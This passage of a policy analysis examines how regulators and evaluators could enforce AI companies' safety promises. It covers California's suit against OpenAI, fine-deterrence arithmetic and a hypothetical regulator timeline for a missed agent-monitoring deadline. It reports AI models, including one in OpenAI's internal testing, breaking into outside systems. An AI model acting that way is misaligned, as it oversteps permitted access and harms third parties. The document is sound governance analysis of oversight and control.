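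The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it can apply to a misleading safety promise in any document. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by the community. The state argues that people who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

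The suit asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices. Xinhua reports that the suit also seeks restitution and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

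The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, it would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each one separately, the same formula would give $5 billion, though neither figure is a forecast.

One reason to prefer these laws to SB 53 is that a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 allows only a fine. Another is that the attack came from internal testing, which OpenAI's compliance framework mostly leaves out. SB 53 may still be used later, since the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation* (2026) says the state is monitoring AI companies' compliance with its laws more broadly.

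OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their models entered outside systems, which could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Those disclosures are a weak defense against the claim about misleading assurances, because that claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true.

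If California wins on that claim, voluntary safety promises will carry more legal weight in the state, including those a company leaves out of its compliance framework. Companies might then make their promises more accurate or publish fewer of them.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three main proposals for regulating the most capable models, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Blocking a model would be a much heavier penalty than a $1 million fine.

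The bills differ most in when the government would see the evidence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a company that hadn't finished its safety work would have to wait. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, which could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

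None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could still penalize a company for breaking its own framework even if a federal regulator had approved its model.

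## Responding to missed deadlines

When a company misses a safety deadline, the overseer should first find out why and limit the danger, then consider punishment. A fine with a low cap does little to deter a large AI company, because delay can easily be worth more than the fine. Stopping the company from using or releasing the model until the fix works is usually a stronger incentive, and it protects people in the meantime.

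### Seven steps and their triggers

| Step | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Ask why | Any missed date |
| Require an interim safeguard | The danger remains and nothing temporary limits it |
| Set a new date, approved at a higher level | The reason is credible and the interim safeguard works |
| Publish the miss | A high-risk promise is late, or any other promise is more than 30 days late |
| Restrict use or release of the model | No interim safeguard works, or the company misses the second date on a high-risk promise |
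| Fine the company | It misses the second date without a good reason, or hides a problem |
| Go to court | It defies a restriction, withholds evidence or refuses to pay |

This order suits ordinary cases. If a model could already help someone build a biological weapon, the overseer should restrict the model on day 0 and ask questions afterwards.

An overseer's response to a delay should depend on the reason for it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month limit. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the limit to six months. The explanation is plausible, because rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but a three-day delay is weak grounds for adding three months to the limit. An outside overseer could have extended it by a few weeks instead.

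Publicly reporting a missed deadline takes few resources and sometimes works without a fine, as Google's Project Zero has found with software makers. It is less effective when few people notice, as with missed corporate climate targets.

### When a fine deters

A fine deters a delay if:

chance of a penalty × fine > value of the delay to the company

The value of the delay is whatever the company gains by postponing the fix, such as keeping its engineers on the next product or continuing to sell a model without an expensive safeguard.

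Suppose a company gains $100,000 for each day it delays a promised safety fix. The maximum fine is $1 million, as under California's SB 53, and the company expects a 50 per cent chance of having to pay it.

0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

$500,000 ÷ $100,000 = 5 days

The fine deters only delays shorter than five days. Better enforcement wouldn't help much, since even a fine that was certain to be imposed would deter only delays shorter than ten days. To deter a 90-day delay with the same 50 per cent chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $18 million. A flat fine also gives a company that is already late no reason to hurry, because the fine is the same after 100 days as after six.

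The table compares other kinds of fine for the same company, assuming it has yearly revenue of $20 billion.

| Fine | Chance of paying | Delays it deters |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, flat | 50% | Under 5 days |
| $250,000 a day, no limit | 50% | All |
| $250,000 a day, for at most 30 days | 50% | Under 37.5 days |
| 3 per cent of yearly revenue ($600 million) | 50% | Under 3,000 days |
| 3 per cent of yearly revenue ($600 million) | 1% | Under 60 days |

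A daily fine suits lateness best because it grows with every extra day. Here it has to exceed $200,000 a day ($100,000 ÷ 0.5). If the number of days is capped, delay beyond the cap adds nothing to the fine, as with a flat fine. A fine based on revenue is larger for larger companies, but laws usually set only a maximum percentage, and a regulator may impose far less.

The calculation leaves out some of the harm delay does to the company, such as lost customers and staff who resign in protest. It also assumes that managers care about a fine that might arrive three years later, when some of them will have left. And it compares the fine only with the company's gain, but no fine makes the delay acceptable if the missing safeguard could prevent thousands of deaths.

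### Penalties in other fields

The US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives employers a date for correcting a hazard. After that date, the maximum fine is $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days, according to Gilmore (2026), in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*. The most an employer would normally pay is therefore:

30 × $16,550 = $496,500

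That could ruin a small builder, but it is slightly less than the hypothetical AI company gains from five days of delay. Many employers also pay less than the maximum. OSHA's general discount is 70 per cent for employers with up to 25 employees, and ISHN (2026) notes that settlements also reduce penalties. These amounts show what an employer risks, but not whether the daily fine makes employers fix hazards sooner.

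Pollution regulators often settle lawsuits through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* explains. A decree can include stipulated penalties, sums the two sides agree on in advance for each missed duty. They then don't have to argue about the amount after a miss, but the regulator still has to notice the miss and demand payment.

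The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had trouble tracking consent decrees and processing penalties promptly. Its inspector general warned that poor tracking could let illegal emissions go undetected (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2015). Staff are supposed to send the final demand for a stipulated penalty to EPA's finance centre within five business days, but the inspector general later found that they needed to do so more promptly (EPA, 2022).

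The chance of a penalty can also fall while the maximum stays the same. Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counted 40 settlements of lawsuits against polluters in 2025, down from 186 in 2013. EPA (2026) reported concluding 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. Both could be right, because EPA can also penalise companies without suing them. But a company has less to fear from a small administrative case than from a lawsuit.

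Some decrees tie the penalty to what the company sells. *United States of America v. Med-Pharmex, Inc. et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, requires a drug maker that breaks its decree to pay $5,000 a day, another $5,000 for each violation, and five times the retail value of every unlawful shipment. A fine of five times the company's gain deters violations whenever the chance of paying it is above one in five, however large the gain. But the decree also has a yearly cap, so the fine stops growing with the gain when shipments are large.

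FDA can go further and ask a court to order a company to stop all shipments. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2020) reports that FDA sees these orders both as a way to correct violations and as a warning to other companies.

In April 2024 a court approved a decree against Philips Respironics, which makes breathing machines. The company can't resume normal operations until FDA confirms in writing that the company is complying, although it can still supply devices that FDA considers medically necessary. The decree also covers five executives by name, according to Ropes & Gray's *Medical Device Enforcement Update* (2024). Each day of delay costs the company sales, so FDA doesn't have to work out how large a fine would make it comply.

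Such a strong measure can arrive late. MedTech Dive reported that Philips had received warning letters in 2011 and 2014. The 2011 letter concerned unreported ventilator malfunctions, so FDA didn't necessarily tolerate the same problem for 13 years. But if an AI regulator took a decade to move from warnings to restrictions, the models involved would no longer be in use.

An approval that lapses automatically would be faster, because the regulator wouldn't have to prove a breach or start a case. For example, a company's permission to use a model could end on 30 June unless an outside tester had confirmed that a promised safeguard worked. The company could then lose its permission because the tester was slow, so the tester would need a deadline too. As in the Philips decree, there should be an exception for uses that people depend on, such as in a hospital.

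American regulators have another reason not to rely on fines alone. In 2025 a federal court in Texas found that the right to a jury trial applies to FDA fines under the tobacco law, as McKnight, Bender and Barrett explain in *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA*. If other courts extend that reasoning, more regulators will have to win in court before they can collect fines, making them slower and less certain.

### Do harsh penalties lead to weaker promises?

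A company that faces a large penalty for breaking a safety promise can respond by promising less, choosing vague words, or deciding that its model isn't dangerous enough to need the safeguard. This is the best argument against harsh penalties, and someone who worked under a strict policy has described the pressure to respond in these ways.

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, concluding that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds would have meant pausing or slowing development. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

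GovAI points out that keeping the pledge and relying on its exception for less careful competitors would also have given Anthropic a bad incentive to argue that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

Anthropic's records suggest that the pressure could have affected its decisions. In February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of the thresholds for automated research required more subjective judgement than it would like. In May 2025, the month it introduced its filters against biological weapons, it had also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change made the standard easier to meet, though the old one may have been unrealistic.

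Karnofsky's account also gives evidence for strict promises. He believes the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required many departments to cooperate, and he doubts they would have without something like the policy. He thinks this goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable, unlike the goal of protecting a model from the best state-backed hackers within a couple of years.

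In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that public anger at broken promises was what enforced the policy, so Anthropic shouldn't treat that anger as a reason to stop making firm promises. He thinks goals are helpful but do little to bind a company that later changes its mind. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the pledge later. He also quotes METR's Chris Painter, who worries that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

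In a follow-up on his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz passes on another critic's argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the model abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. He accepts, however, that Anthropic's new Risk Reports are more likely to be honest because they can't block a release.

The reports do seem candid. After reading the August 2026 edition, Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that he had been wrong to be sceptical, because Anthropic had revealed alarming problems that it didn't have to disclose. This supports Karnofsky only weakly, because Anthropic introduced the reports when it dropped the pledge. The candour may come from having to write the reports rather than from dropping the pledge.

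Much of the pressure Karnofsky describes arises because the company that would face the penalty also judges whether its model is dangerous. Giving that judgement to an outside evaluator would remove some of the pressure. A missed deadline is simpler to judge, because an overseer can establish that a safeguard is late without deciding how dangerous the model is.

### Reducing the side effects

**The law should set minimum promises.** A company can't escape a penalty by promising less if the law requires the promise. But if the minimum applies only to models the company itself rates as dangerous, the company still has a reason to give them low ratings. The minimum should therefore apply to every model above a certain size, or depend on an outsider's rating.

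Karnofsky observes that governments find it easier to require safety measures that companies already use. Mowshowitz replies that this is a reason for companies to keep making commitments, since the law may later require what they promised voluntarily.

**Penalise concealment more than lateness.** Suppose the fine for an admitted delay is $1 million, and a company that hides a delay has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Hiding it is a bad bet only if the fine for concealment is more than:

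$1 million ÷ 0.2 = $5 million

US vehicle safety law sets a much lower maximum fine for misleading reports than for safety violations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) gives a limit of $1 million for a related series of false or misleading reports and $105 million for a related series of safety violations. Prison sentences of up to 15 years for falsifying or withholding information partly make up for the lower fine.

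Raising the chance of discovery also helps. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy that gives employees more ways to report possible breaches of its safety rules. It is still hard to prove that a company hid a risk rather than misjudged it, so the heavier fine works best for false statements about facts, such as test results.

**Early disclosure should reduce the penalty.** If prompt disclosure cuts the fine for lateness from $1 million to $250,000, the fine for concealment needs to exceed only $1.25 million. EPA offers lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. In fiscal 2025, it received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. Companies use the policy, but nobody knows how many violations they did not report.

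A discount on the penalty can also make it too cheap for companies to miss deadlines. An overseer should offer one only while an interim safeguard is working, and refuse it to companies that keep asking.

**Research goals should be treated differently from required safeguards.** An honest research project can fail or change direction. One of Anthropic's security projects aimed to develop "provable inference", a way to prove which model produced an output. By October 2026 Anthropic had renamed the project "inference verification" because it had concluded that other methods could provide the same assurance. A fine for abandoning the original method would have punished a reasonable decision.

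An overseer can penalise a company for not doing the promised experiments or not reporting the results. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum levels of staffing or spending for its safety goals. An overseer could check whether it had met them even if the research failed.

Companies might then relabel required safeguards as research. Whatever the company calls it, work is a required safeguard if a model already in use depends on it to be safe. The company should restrict that model until the safeguard is in place.

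Even with all four measures, companies would still have some reason to word their promises vaguely wherever the law lets them write their own, so an overseer needs to review each promise's wording before accepting it.

### A missed deadline from day 0 to day 90

A hypothetical company runs AI agents in 100 separate computer environments. It has promised that by 1 March a monitor will watch all 100 and stop any agent that tries to break into an outside system. The promise is high-risk. The regulator can restrict the company's models and fine it $250,000 a day.

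| Day | What the regulator learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor covers 70 environments. The company reports the miss but hadn't asked for more time. | Ask why, with an answer due in two days |
| 2 | The company had moved engineers to a product launch. | Order it to disconnect the other 30 environments from the internet by day 5 |
| 5 | An inspector finds 28 disconnected and two still online. | Stop all agents in those two |
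| 10 | All 30 are now disconnected. The board's safety committee has returned the engineers and proposes finishing by day 45. | Accept the new date, suspend the fine and publish the miss |
| 45 | The monitor covers 90 environments. | Stop all agents in the other ten, block the company's next model release and reinstate the fine from day 0 |
| 60 | The company says the work is complete, but an outside tester gets past the monitor in four environments. The company's own test had found the same weakness on day 55. | Keep the restrictions and investigate possible concealment |
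| 85 | The company submits a repaired monitor. | Order a retest of all 100 environments |
| 90 | The tester can't get past the monitor in any of them. | Lift the restrictions, close the item provisionally and issue the fine |

The regulator waits until day 10 to publish because an earlier announcement could have alerted attackers to environments that were still exposed. By then the interim safeguard is working.

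The fine covers 85 days, because the company wasn't responsible for the last five, when the tester was working:

85 × $250,000 = $21.25 million

If each day of delay was worth $100,000, the company gained $8.5 million before subtracting the cost of the restrictions. Even with only a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, the expected fine is about $10.6 million, so the delay was not worth it. If the fine had started on day 45, it would have been $10 million, or $5 million in expectation, and the delay would have been worth it.

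This is why the extension on day 10 should suspend the fine without cancelling it. If the company had finished by day 45, the regulator would have dropped the fine as a reward for reporting the miss and keeping the interim safeguard in place. A company could exploit this by planning to be 45 days late, so the regulator shouldn't make the same offer the next time that company misses a deadline.

The finding on day 60 needs a separate investigation. The company may have hidden the failed test, or the team that ran it may not have told the people who declared the work complete. If the company refuses to hand over the test records or restarts agents that the regulator has stopped, the regulator should go to court immediately instead of waiting for day 90.

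### What an evaluator can do without legal powers

An evaluator such as METR could ask the same questions on day 0, but the company could refuse to answer. The evaluator could test the monitor only if the company gave it access, and it couldn't stop the agents, block the next release or impose a fine.

The evaluator's main power is to tell others what it found. On day 45 it could inform the board and publish the second missed date. On day 60 it could publish the failed test and refuse to endorse the company's claim that the work was complete. To do this safely, it needs a contract that guarantees its right to publish and to contact regulators, signed before any deadline passes. If the company ends the contract early, the evaluator should be free to say so and to list what it hadn't tested.

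The contract can also include some of the stronger steps. The company could agree not to release its next model until the evaluator has retested the monitor, or to pay a set amount for each day of delay. The money should go to someone other than the evaluator, which would otherwise profit from finding failures. GovAI also suggests that a company could require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. The board could then block a release, while an outside evaluator can only criticise it.

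A regulator can demand evidence and impose penalties without the company's consent, but its powers depend on the law. The European Commission could itself order the restrictions on day 45. California's attorney general would probably have to ask a court for them, as he has in the state's suit against OpenAI. The agents could keep running while the judge considered the request.
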